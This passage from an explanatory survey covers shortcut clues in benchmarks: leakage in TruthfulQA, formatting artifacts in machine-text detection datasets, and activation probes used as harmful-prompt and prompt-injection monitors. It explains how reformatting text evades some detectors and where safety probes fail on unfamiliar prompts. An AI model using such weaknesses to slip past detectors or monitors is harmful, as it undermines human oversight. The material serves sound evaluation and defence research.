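3. Give each pair a score. For every feature whose difference in the pair has the same sign as the average difference, multiply the size of the pair's difference by the size of the weight, and add up the results. Features that point the other way add nothing.
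4. Remove the pair with the highest score and return to step 1. Stop when the cross-validated AUC is at or below a chosen threshold.
5. Go through the removed pairs and put back any that leave the AUC at or below the threshold. Repeat until no more can return.

In symbols, the score of pair i is

b(i) = Σ |β(f)| × |Δz(i, f)|

where β(f) is the weight of feature f, Δz(i, f) is the difference in standard deviations, and the sum includes only the features that point the usual way.

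Suppose the weight is 0.8 for negation words and 0.1 for length, and true answers are longer and contain more negation words on average. In one pair, the true answer is two standard deviations higher on negation and half a standard deviation shorter. The pair scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and length adds nothing. In another pair, the false answer contains the negation and the true one is half a standard deviation longer, so the pair scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The algorithm removes the first pair early and tends to keep the second, which helps balance the data.

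With a threshold of 0.53, 476 of the 790 pairs remained, including 89 that the last step had put back. The AUC was 0.528 and the accuracy 52.2%. Refitting after every removal was essential. When the researchers scored the pairs once and removed them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. This is probably because a denial becomes a sign of a false answer once most of the true denials are gone, a reversal that Gururangan and colleagues had warned of in SNLI.

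As with OLMo-Detect, the selection partly guarantees the low AUC, and other clues may have survived. Measuring how much of the 83% remains would require fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the options of the pruned set, and the result would still partly reflect the model's knowledge of the world.

Pruning also changed what the benchmark covers. Only 6 of the 22 questions about superstitions and 1 of the 10 about politics remain, compared with 78 of the 100 in the general category "Misconceptions". Pruning probably removed most of the superstition questions because the true answer to "What happens if...?" is so often "Nothing".

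### Did the leak distort the rankings?

Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models on the full benchmark and on the pruned one. The rank correlation was 0.915, where 1 means the same order, or a typical shift of 1.7 places. Some shift is inevitable with fewer questions, so they also ranked the models on 50 random subsets of 476 pairs. The average correlation with the full benchmark was 0.961, or a typical shift of about 1.1 places. Of these subsets, 8% had a lower correlation than the pruned benchmark.

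So removing the leaky pairs changed the models' ranking only slightly more than removing random pairs usually does. A dataset can leak a lot and still rank models correctly if the models don't use the leak or all use it equally. If they all use it equally, every score is too high but the ranking stays the same, so the correlation can't show that the scores themselves are sound.

It is also an easy test to pass. The pruned pairs make up 60% of the full benchmark, so the two rankings share most of their data. The models range from distilgpt2, a tiny GPT-2-era network, to Qwen2.5-14B, and almost any reasonable benchmark would rank many of them correctly. Ranking closely matched models would be a more sensitive test.

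Pruning by style doesn't fix every fault a benchmark can have. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) searched the web for TruthfulQA's questions together with their answers and found 47% of them, so a model may have memorised the answers.

### Inferring the hidden question

A model might score well from the answer choices alone by inferring the question from them and then answering it, rather than by using surface clues. That takes knowledge and reasoning, so a word-count model couldn't do it.

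Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested this on models that are now old. They had LLaMA-2 write a question to fit the four options of a school science problem and then answer its own question. In 42% of the 43 cases they examined where it had picked the correct option and one of the options answered its question, the invented question meant the same as the original. When it had picked a wrong option, the questions never matched. They concluded that inferring the question explains some, but not all, of the choices-only accuracy.

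Newer models write out their reasoning, which gives some idea of how they choose. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the options without the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% of the science problems right, more than twice the chance level. The researchers read 180 reasoning texts from three of the models and found five strategies. Four use knowledge or reasoning: recalling facts, ruling out false options, noticing what the options have in common, and guessing the question. The fifth is using shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of the cases where it answered correctly and 9% of the cases where it answered incorrectly.

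This is suggestive, but the model may have picked an option before it inferred the question. A model that has already picked an option, for whatever reason, will tend to write a question that the option answers. If the option is correct, that question will often resemble the original. We would therefore expect a match whether the model really inferred the question or picked the option through a lucky trick and added an explanation afterwards.

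The BenchMarker toolkit has GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each answer from the options alone and guess the question. Another language model call checks whether the guess means the same as the original. The toolkit flags a shortcut only if the models choose the correct option and the guessed question does not match the original. It combines the three models' results by majority vote.

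| Benchmark | Correct without the question | Flagged as a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 88% | 20% |
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% |
| TruthfulQA, original version | 83% | 6% |
| ARC (school science) | 55% | 6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 49% | 9% |

PIQA also shows how little the six surface features can detect. Their AUC was 0.509, practically chance, yet the three language models usually chose the correct answer without the question. Most of that success probably comes from knowledge of how things work.

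On TruthfulQA, the rule reduces the share of questions with an apparent shortcut from 83% to 6%, or about 25 of the 409 tested. This estimate depends heavily on the judge, whose verdicts differed from a human annotator's on 18% of a validation set. About 315 questions counted as harmless because the judge decided that the guess matched. If one in ten of those verdicts were wrong, the share of questions with shortcuts would more than double.

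A larger difficulty is that TruthfulQA's options often reveal the question. Given options about seeds passing through your digestive system and watermelons growing in your stomach, anyone can guess that the question is about eating watermelon seeds. A model's guess will therefore match the real question whether it chose its answer from knowledge, by picking the odd one out or by preferring denials. This is why BenchMarker can flag only 6% of the questions even though Turner found that at least one of the two guessing rules applied to about 85% of them. Turner counted the questions on which a trick would help, while BenchMarker counts those for which it finds no better explanation than a trick. The 6% is thus closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often models use tricks.

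Changing the options can help tell the explanations apart when reading a model's guesses can't. In one science problem, the correct answer for what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat was a car engine. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it without the question because the other options, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, are all found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

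Namjoo and colleagues ran a similar test for TruthfulQA's style. They had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer is longer, hedged and opens with a negation, while the true answer is a short, plain statement. They then trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine pretrained models, once with all of TruthfulQA's pairs and once with the pruned set. A classifier that had learned which statements are true should do well on the new pairs whichever set it was trained on.

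When trained on all the pairs, the classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer in only 26.7% of the reversed pairs, far below chance, so it had learned to rely on style. Training on the pruned set raised this to 45.0%. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly, and none changed significantly on another 131 pairs written without regard to style. The false answers in the reversed pairs are often contorted, which may have made them harder to judge, but both versions of each classifier were tested on the same sentences.

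The logistic regression on the six features got every reversed pair wrong, even after training on the pruned set of 476 pairs. The pattern left in that set is weak, but it has the same direction as before pruning.

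## Machine-written text: formatting that word counts cannot see

Words such as "no" and "nothing" help distinguish TruthfulQA's true answers, and a bag-of-words model can count them. In some benchmarks for detecting machine-written text, however, the strongest clue is in the line breaks and spacing, which the model discards before counting.

A detector classifies a text as written by a person or by a language model. Some detectors score as high as 99.9% on standard datasets. Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024), in *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, note that detectors do much worse on texts from outside these datasets, and ask whether poor datasets explain the high scores. Language models write better every year, so detection should be getting harder.

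Researchers don't have to label human and machine texts by hand, because they know where each one came from. For the arXiv part of *M4*, a widely used benchmark, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) sampled 3,000 abstracts from an existing collection and had language models write new ones from the titles. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used titles in the same way for BBC articles, film reviews, recipes and other texts. Sharing a title keeps the topics similar, but a human text carries the formatting of the archive that stored it, while a machine text comes straight from the model.

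Wang and colleagues warned that newlines and bullet points in the machine texts could keep detectors from learning more general signals. In their arXiv abstracts, however, the clue that remained was mostly in the human texts.

### Twenty-seven features and no words

In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Anastasia Voznyuk and Andrey Grabovoy examined ten sets of scientific texts from six sources. They drew a balanced sample of up to 10,000 texts per class from each set and trained a logistic regression on 27 surface features, using five-fold cross-validation. None of the features records which words a text contains. Four measure formatting, namely the rates of line breaks, repeated spaces, curly quotes and em dashes.

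They repeated the test after normalising the texts by replacing line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and curly quotes and long dashes with plain ones. For comparison, they trained a TF-IDF model on words and word pairs. In the table, the four formatting features are scored by AUC and everything else by macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores. On balanced data, random guessing gets a macro-F1 of about 0.5, and always predicting the same class gets 0.333.

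| Texts | 27 features | 27 features, normalised | Formatting only (AUC) | TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| COLING 2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.998 |
| SemEval 2024, peer reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.709 | 0.947 |
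| COLING 2025, peer reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.708 | 0.967 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 |
| GPABench2, physics abstracts | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 | 0.999 |
| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

Normalising lowered the surface model's score by 0.199 to 0.268 on the arXiv abstracts and by at most 0.027 on the other texts. The TF-IDF scores did not change.

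The human arXiv abstracts keep the line breaks of their source files, with a median line length of 76 characters, just under the traditional limit of 80. The median for the machine abstracts is about 480, because the models returned most of them as one or two long blocks. Every human abstract in the M4 and SemEval sets also contains a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine ones. Classifying a text as human if it contains a double space is therefore 99% accurate on the SemEval abstracts.

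In the 2025 set, the difference in double spaces had disappeared, but 90.6% of the human abstracts still contained a line break, compared with 26.3% of the machine ones. A rule based only on whether there is a line break would be right about 82% of the time. The surface model does better because it also uses the rate of line breaks and other features.

The three arXiv results are not independent, because the SemEval 2024 and COLING 2025 competitions used data derived from M4. They show that one mistake in collecting texts passed through three generations of a benchmark, not that such mistakes are common. The comparison with the competition winners is also rough. Voznyuk and Grabovoy compare their 0.997 with the 0.975 accuracy of the best SemEval system, but that system had to handle other domains and unfamiliar generators, while the surface model was trained and tested on the same kind of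 abstract.

### What the tokenizer deletes

The two lines below show the same invented passage, formatted first as in an archive and then as in a language model's output. The symbol ␣ stands for a space and ↵ for a line break.

```
We test a “simple” method.␣␣It works↵well — even on noise.
We test a "simple" method. It works well - even on noise.
```

By default, scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer* ignores capitals, punctuation, spacing and one-letter words, so both lines become "we", "test", "simple", "method", "it", "works", "well", "even", "on" and "noise", each counted once. The word pairs are also the same, since "works" and "well" are counted as a pair whether a space or a line break separates them. No classifier trained on these counts can tell the lines apart, however much training data it has.

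A TF-IDF test can therefore make a benchmark look much harder than it is. The three sets with arXiv abstracts have the lowest TF-IDF scores of the ten, although double spaces almost completely reveal the label in two of them. TF-IDF is still a standard baseline for detecting machine-written text. PAN's competition page, *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, lists a TF-IDF classifier among its baselines. Researchers can make such a test more sensitive to formatting by changing the token pattern so that line breaks and punctuation marks count as tokens, or by running a separate surface model, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy did.

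Neural networks also split text into tokens first, and some of their tokenizers keep the spacing. RoBERTa's tokenizer preserves line breaks and repeated spaces, while DeBERTa's discards them. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned both models on the arXiv abstracts, RoBERTa scored at least 0.995 on all three sets and DeBERTa scored between 0.687 and 0.773. They conclude that scores on these benchmarks are not comparable between models with different tokenizers.

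The tokenizer probably doesn't explain all of DeBERTa's low scores. The TF-IDF model scored between 0.880 and 0.917, although it doesn't use line breaks either. Wang and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned XLM-R, whose tokenizer also discards line breaks, and it correctly labelled all 100 texts in a sample of human and ChatGPT abstracts. Human annotators averaged 72%. One generator is easier to recognise than several, but DeBERTa may also have needed more training or better settings, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy acknowledge.

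### Training on normalised text

A detector that counts line breaks should fail on texts from other sources, and RoBERTa did. After training on any of the three arXiv sets, it scored 0.333 on each of the four sets not derived from M4, so it was giving every text the same label.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy then normalised the texts before training. RoBERTa's average score on the arXiv abstracts fell by 0.225, to about 0.77, while its average on the four outside sets rose from 0.333 to 0.652. The gain depended on the training set:

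| Trained on arXiv abstracts from | Outside sets, original formatting | Outside sets, normalised |
|---|---|---|
| COLING 2025 | 0.333 | 0.744 |
| SemEval 2024 | 0.333 | 0.680 |
| M4 | 0.333 | 0.530 |

Removing the line-break clue thus made RoBERTa learn something that transfers, but the detector trained on M4 stayed close to chance. Averaged over all ten training sets, the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar texts shrank from 0.320 to 0.216. Most of that change came from a 0.074 drop in scores on familiar texts, while scores on unfamiliar texts rose by only 0.030. DeBERTa's results hardly changed, as expected, because it never had access to the line breaks.

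They also tried keeping the normalised texts but giving less weight to examples that the surface model could classify, similar to the reweighting that Serrano and colleagues used on SNLI. This made things worse, because reweighting needs enough examples without the clue and there were hardly any. If the surface model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the example's weight is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Nearly every arXiv abstract had a weight this small, which left little to learn from, and on the SemEval set both networks ended up giving every text the same label.

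### Rewrapping a text to fool a detector

The surface model shows that a clue exists in the data, but not that any detector in use relies on it. To test this, Voznyuk and Grabovoy took machine-written texts and gave them the line lengths, double spaces, quotes and dashes typical of the human texts in the same set. A program checked that every letter and digit stayed the same. As a control, they gave the same texts the typical formatting of the machine class, since any edit might disturb a detector a little. The measure of reliance is

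reliance = share of correct decisions reversed by human formatting − share reversed by machine formatting

They ran this on three public detectors that had not been trained on these benchmarks. For one, a RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT's answers in a dataset called HC3, the reliance was 42 to 58% on the arXiv abstracts. This sounds larger than it is, because the detector had recognised few of the machine abstracts to begin with. On M4 it recognised 183 of 500, and human formatting reversed about 106 more of these decisions than the control did, or 21% of all 500. (The paper's abstract says that rewrapping reverses 20 to 27% of correct decisions, but in the results these figures are the average drop in the detector's score.)

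The introductions in IDMGSP provide a good check because the machine texts there sometimes contain line breaks and the human texts never do. If the detector treats line breaks as a sign of human writing, the result should be reversed, and it was. Machine formatting flipped 41.8% of the correct decisions, and human formatting flipped only 7.9%.

*RAID* contains similar evidence from other kinds of text. Dugan and colleagues set each detector's cutoff so that it wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, then measured the share of machine texts it caught. The HC3 detector caught 44.8% of the unedited texts, 5.2% after they inserted blank lines between some of the sentences, and 0.1% after they doubled a fifth of the spaces between words. Neither edit would change a word count. RADAR, a detector trained against a program that paraphrases text to evade it, caught 70.9% of the unedited texts, 73.7% with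 the blank lines, and 66.1% with the doubled spaces. RADAR's average score also barely changed in the rewrapping experiment on arXiv abstracts.

Across the ten sets, the surface model's score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the HC3 detector's reliance on formatting. The TF-IDF score had a correlation of −0.55, which could be chance with only ten sets. The surface test is therefore a useful warning that this detector may be relying on formatting, but it did not predict how badly detectors trained on one set would do on other sets.

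### Traces of collection and differences of style

Voznyuk and Grabovoy distinguish between pipeline artifacts, which come from how the texts were collected, and real differences between human and machine prose, which a detector can legitimately use. They place GPABench2 and CHEAT in the second category because formatting is almost useless for detection there, while TF-IDF scores at least 0.992. The clearest surface difference in these sets is average word length, which changing the spacing cannot remove.

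But passing the formatting test doesn't show that the remaining clues are stylistic, since words can also come from how the texts were collected. In the Gutenberg books used for membership inference, "ebook" came from the website's standard preface. An abstract might likewise contain a publisher's copyright notice or a phrase that a model copied from its instructions. ChatGPT wrote all the machine abstracts in GPABench2 and CHEAT, and GPABench2 used only four prompt templates. A TF-IDF model could therefore score well by learning the stock phrases that one model produces in response to a few prompts. The score would be about the same whichever of these clues the TF-IDF model used.

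The baseline in *SV-Detect* (2026) mixes the two kinds of clue. It is a logistic regression on patterns that a reader could spot, including em dashes, curly quotes, Markdown formatting, phrases like "In conclusion" and leftover labels from the prompt. Its AUC is between 0.76 and 0.82 on the MIRAGE benchmark and between 0.88 and 0.91 on DetectRL. Some models do use em dashes often, whereas a leftover label is a failure to clean the data. Even the dash is ambiguous, because an archive might have replaced every dash in the human texts with a hyphen. As with "horror" in film reviews, someone has to know where the texts came from to decide whether the clue is legitimate.

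A researcher could spot a copyright notice or a copied instruction by reading the TF-IDF model's highest-weighted words, but would need new data to detect subtler traces. If the model still works on human abstracts from a different publisher, it wasn't relying on the first publisher's boilerplate. If it works on abstracts by another language model, it has learned more than phrases typical of ChatGPT.

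A real difference of style can still mislead a detector when the writing task changes. In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on the works of seven authors, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain, and had them continue passages in the same style. Fast-DetectGPT, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to its words, had an AUC of 0.99 on ChatGPT's texts in M4 but 0.087 on imitations by Qwen3-4B. In about 91% of pairs, then, it rated the real author's text as more machine-like than the imitation.

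Gao and colleagues traced this to features that separate literary from general prose. Judged by these features, the machine versions of general texts were less literary than the human ones, but the imitations were more literary than the originals. Reversing the detector's scores would raise its AUC on these imitations to 0.913 but lower it on ChatGPT's ordinary texts to 0.01.

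## Harmful prompts: word counts compared with activation probes

Most detectors of machine-written text use only the text. A company that wants to detect harmful prompts can also use the internal state of the language model that processes them.

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token in the text it processes. An activation probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. Typically, a researcher runs prompts labelled harmful or harmless through the model, records the activations at the last token, and fits a logistic regression to them. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token, so a probe on one layer has 4,096 weights and a constant. Like a bag-of-words classifier, the probe computes a weighted sum, but its inputs come from a network that has already related the words to one another.

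Probes add little compute because the model computes the activations anyway. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, report that Anthropic uses probes as monitors in many of its products. A word-count model also needs little compute. If it detects harmful prompts about as well as a probe does, the probe's high score is not evidence that the probe responds to what a prompt means.

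### Similar scores on familiar data

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, compared word counts with activation probes on several pairs of datasets, each with one set of harmful prompts, such as AdvBench or HarmBench, and one of harmless prompts, such as the everyday instructions in Alpaca or Dolly. They trained probes on the last-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and tested them on a held-out 20% of the same data. Every probe was more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes, using counts of words and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate, and above 95% on most pairs.

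Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes also rely on surface patterns. The Naive Bayes scores show that these tests are easy to pass without understanding the prompts, but two classifiers can get the same answers for different reasons. If every harmful prompt asks for something dangerous and also contains a word that harmless prompts rarely use, one classifier can respond to the request and the other to the word, and both can score equally well. The scores also weren't always close. At 84% accuracy, Naive Bayes made at least eight times as many errors as a probe that was more than 98% accurate.

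### Harmless prompts that look harmful

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for these cleaned prompts is "harmless". GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing their form but keeping their harmless meaning. The table shows accuracy for probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench.

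| Model | Original test prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Gemma probe still flagged about three quarters of the cleaned prompts, so it was responding largely to their form. All the training prompts in AdvBench's style were harmful, and nothing in the training data showed that content mattered more than style.

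The recovery after paraphrasing supports this explanation, but the evidence would be stronger if the probe still flagged harmful prompts paraphrased in the same way. Otherwise, the probe may label any prompt in an unfamiliar style as harmless.

When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were safe, the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. Even a probe on the first layer, where a model has barely begun to combine the words, was 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, so the test on familiar data evidently required very little of what the models could do.

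The probes also reacted to individual words. The XSTest prompt set includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these questions.

Not all probes react to alarming words. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested detectors on 100 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. TF-IDF flagged 22% of them, and MiniLM, a small pretrained text model, flagged 43%. Probes trained on one language model and then adapted to another flagged none, though with only 100 prompts, their true false alarm rate could be up to about 3%. The prompts and training data differ from those in the 2025 study, so the contrast shows only that a probe's reaction to alarming words depends on how it is built and trained.

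### When the source gives away the label

In each of the 2025 tests, all the harmful prompts came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another. A classifier could therefore label prompts correctly by identifying their dataset, perhaps from their length, typical opening or punctuation, much as a classifier could separate the two halves of WikiMIA by identifying the year. A random split can't reveal this, as with the corpus of real and fake news.

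Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, merging two similar datasets to leave 17. Six of these contained only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both. A logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's activations identified a prompt's dataset 89.1% of the time, so the information needed to use the dataset as a shortcut to the label was easy to find.

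Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained a probe on the other 16 and tested it on the missing one. The AUC over all held-out prompts combined was 0.912, compared with 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. This means the probes ranked 8.8% of harmful-harmless pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.4%. Gemma-3-27B's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.920, and Qwen-3.5-2B's fell from 0.998 to 0.829.

AUCs near 1 are hard to compare by eye. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) converts them into a distance. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

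d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.996 gives a distance of 3.75, and 0.912 gives 1.91. Under this assumption, leaving out the dataset roughly halves the separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

Six of the datasets have official test sets, so word counts and activation probes can be compared directly. The probe was tested both with and without training on other prompts from the same dataset.

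| Dataset | Malicious prompts | Dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Jayavibhav has the largest fall, at 25 points. Half of its prompts are harmless, so recognising the dataset isn't enough to identify a prompt's label. That shortcut therefore can't explain the whole fall. A dataset may also have its own definition of malicious, clues that separate the classes only within that dataset, or a kind of attack missing from the others.

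Fomin tried to isolate the effect of the shortcut by decomposing the activations into many simpler features. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign when one of the datasets was left out of training. But deleting those 14 lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points, probably because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the fall.

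Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified which dataset a prompt came from. This lowered average accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset of malicious emails and fell by 34 on another set of attacks. The directions that identify a prompt's source also help show whether it is malicious, so removing them discards useful evidence. None of the seven remedies that Fomin tested improved average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

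### Near-zero accuracy and an AUC of 0.912

Wang and colleagues had also tested their probes on unfamiliar datasets, with much worse results. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 30.5% on HarmBench and from 0.4% to 43.4% on AdvBench. The two studies trained on different data and used different measures, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the other study's AUC of 0.912.

Both included the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so part of the difference can be checked directly:

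| Training data | Accuracy on HarmBench | Accuracy on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions (Wang and colleagues) | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTails (Wang and colleagues) | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| The 16 datasets other than the one tested (Fomin) | 42.8% | 90.8% |

More varied training data seems to have helped a lot, though the studies also used different classifiers. Much of the improvement came from training data similar to the test data. In Fomin's tests, the training data included HarmBench when the probe was tested on AdvBench, and vice versa. When both were left out of training, accuracy on the two together fell from 71% to 45%.

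Results also depend on whether the measure is accuracy or AUC. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the share of prompts that score above a fixed cutoff. For example, if two harmless prompts score 0.1 and 0.2, and two harmful prompts from a new dataset score 0.3 and 0.4, a cutoff of 0.5 gives 0% accuracy on the harmful prompts. The AUC is still 1, because both harmful prompts score higher than both harmless ones, and a cutoff between 0.2 and 0.3 would separate the two groups.

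The 2025 probes didn't rank prompts perfectly. When trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged none of the HarmBench prompts and 10.2% of Dolly's harmless ones. The flagged Dolly prompts must have scored above every HarmBench prompt, so the AUC for these two datasets could be anywhere from 0 to 0.898. The accuracies can't narrow that range because they don't show how the probe ranked prompts on the same side of the cutoff. The 0% accuracy on HarmBench therefore shows that the probe failed at that cutoff, but not that its scores were useless.

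The pooled AUC also has a weakness: each left-out dataset had its own probe, so the AUC often compares a harmful prompt scored by one probe with a harmless prompt scored by another. If one probe tends to give higher scores than the other, that difference affects the AUC, as does each probe's ability to rank prompts. The accuracies for each dataset are more useful to someone who has to choose a single cutoff. They range from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly, and depend on details of the probe. Reading the activations at the final token of the formatted prompt instead of the last token of the user's message raised accuracy on HarmBench to 65%, but lowered it from 71% to 29% on a dataset of malicious emails.

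### Word counts outside their training data

The neural network that Górski and colleagues trained on harmful Polish text only narrowly beat TF-IDF on validation data, with an F1 of 0.911 against 0.868. Both models dropped by more than 40 points on 520 adversarial prompts from outside the training data, to 0.496 and 0.462.

They attribute much of the difficulty to style. The outside prompts are commands addressed to a chatbot, while most of the training texts are statements, such as social media comments. Adding invented requests about crime, written in the style of the test prompts, to the training data raised the network's score for crime by about 40 points. The form of a request mattered as well as its subject, as it did with the cleaned English prompts.

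The gap of 3.4 points on outside data is a poor estimate of the network's advantage. Vulgar texts are so rare in the outside set that one test split contained only four. If a classifier raises no false alarms and finds three of the four instead of two, its F1 for that category rises from 0.67 to 0.86, which adds almost 4 points to the average over five categories.

The cutoffs make an even larger difference. Górski and colleagues set the cutoffs for both models on validation data, though not on exactly the same texts. When they instead adjusted the network's probabilities and cutoffs on 172 of the outside prompts, its F1 on the other 348 was 0.699. But those 172 prompts included almost no safe text, and the adjusted network flagged every safe text as crime. A fair comparison with the word-count model would recalibrate both models the same way, on data with enough safe text.

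Broad tests may also hide how little a word-count model can do. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), TF-IDF models had AUCs of 0.976 to 0.987 on a broad collection of prompts, but only 0.535 to 0.567, barely better than chance, on 70 closely matched pairs. Words that separate harmful topics from harmless ones are of little use when both prompts in a pair are about the same topic.

But hard negatives don't always put word counts at a disadvantage. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors on a mixture of AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Deepset. Transformers did best overall, including on HarmBench prompts mixed with Alpaca's harmless instructions, but TF-IDF remained competitive on a test where the harmless prompts contain words typical of attacks. Such words can cause false alarms in stronger text models too. In *Train Once, Transfer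 Where?*, MiniLM had almost twice as many false alarms as TF-IDF on prompts of this kind.

### Prompt injection: the position in a conversation

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in an email or web page to make an AI agent do something its user did not request. Kale and Vishwanath tested probes for detecting these attacks on six open models in AgentDojo, which simulates four applications, including banking and travel booking.

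The standard test compares moments when an agent has just read planted text with other moments from the same conversations. The probes had AUCs of 0.97 to 1.00. A logistic regression given neither the words nor the activations reached 0.96 to 0.98 on applications that were in its training data. Its only inputs were four numbers for the position in the conversation and three for the lengths of texts. The planted text tends to arrive at predictable points and makes a document longer. Like the line breaks in the arXiv abstracts, these clues don't appear in ordinary word counts, so a TF-IDF baseline alone would have missed them.

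Kale and Vishwanath then compared each attack with three kinds of harmless case at the same moment of the same task. A "clean twin" has no planted text, a "look-alike" has a harmless notice in the attack's formatting, and the third kind has a harmless instruction meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They also added clean twins and look-alikes to the training data. The table shows medians over the six models for logistic regressions on activations and on TF-IDF counts of the text the agent had just read. It covers applications seen during training.

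| Classifier | AUC, attack against twin | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, standard training data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 81% |
| TF-IDF, standard training data | 0.97 | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Probe, with harmless matches | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 33% |
| TF-IDF, with harmless matches | 0.99 | 8% | 4% | 11% |

(Probes trained by the usual recipe did worse still. They flagged 80% of twins and 98% of look-alikes.)

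Both methods learned the wrong clue from the standard data, and both improved greatly when the training data made that clue useless. Changing the training data made far more difference here than switching between activations and words. TF-IDF was better on every measure in the table, but AgentDojo suits it because a few repeated strings identify many of the attacks. The attacks share their formatting, and within an application they reuse the same fictional account.

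The probes did better when the attacker's request appeared without its usual formatting. In applications seen in training, the improved probe flagged 96% of these requests and the improved TF-IDF model flagged 85%. In applications that neither had seen in training, the probe flagged 58% and the TF-IDF model 0%.

A good ranking also doesn't guarantee good detection in a new application. TF-IDF still had an AUC of 0.99 for formatted attacks against their twins. But with a cutoff that flagged 1% of normal text in the training applications, it caught only 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 82% for the probe. When the cutoff was set using the new application's own normal text, TF-IDF caught 87% and the probe 74%. A new application's vocabulary evidently shifts the word-count model's scores, and someone who knows the size of the shift can correct for it.

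### A "zero-label" probe against a trained baseline

A comparison between a probe and a text baseline can also depend on which labels each one used. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) transferred probes from one language model to others. They trained the probes on Qwen-2.5-7B's activations for labelled texts. They then ran unlabelled texts through this model and a second one, and learned a linear map between the two sets of activations. They call the result "zero-label" because it needs no labelled activations from the second model.

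The table gives their AUCs and those of a logistic regression on TF-IDF counts. Jailbreaking means trying to get a model to break its safety rules, and moderation means detecting content that a platform would remove.

| Task | TF-IDF | Original probe | Carried over to Qwen-2.5-3B | Carried over to Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
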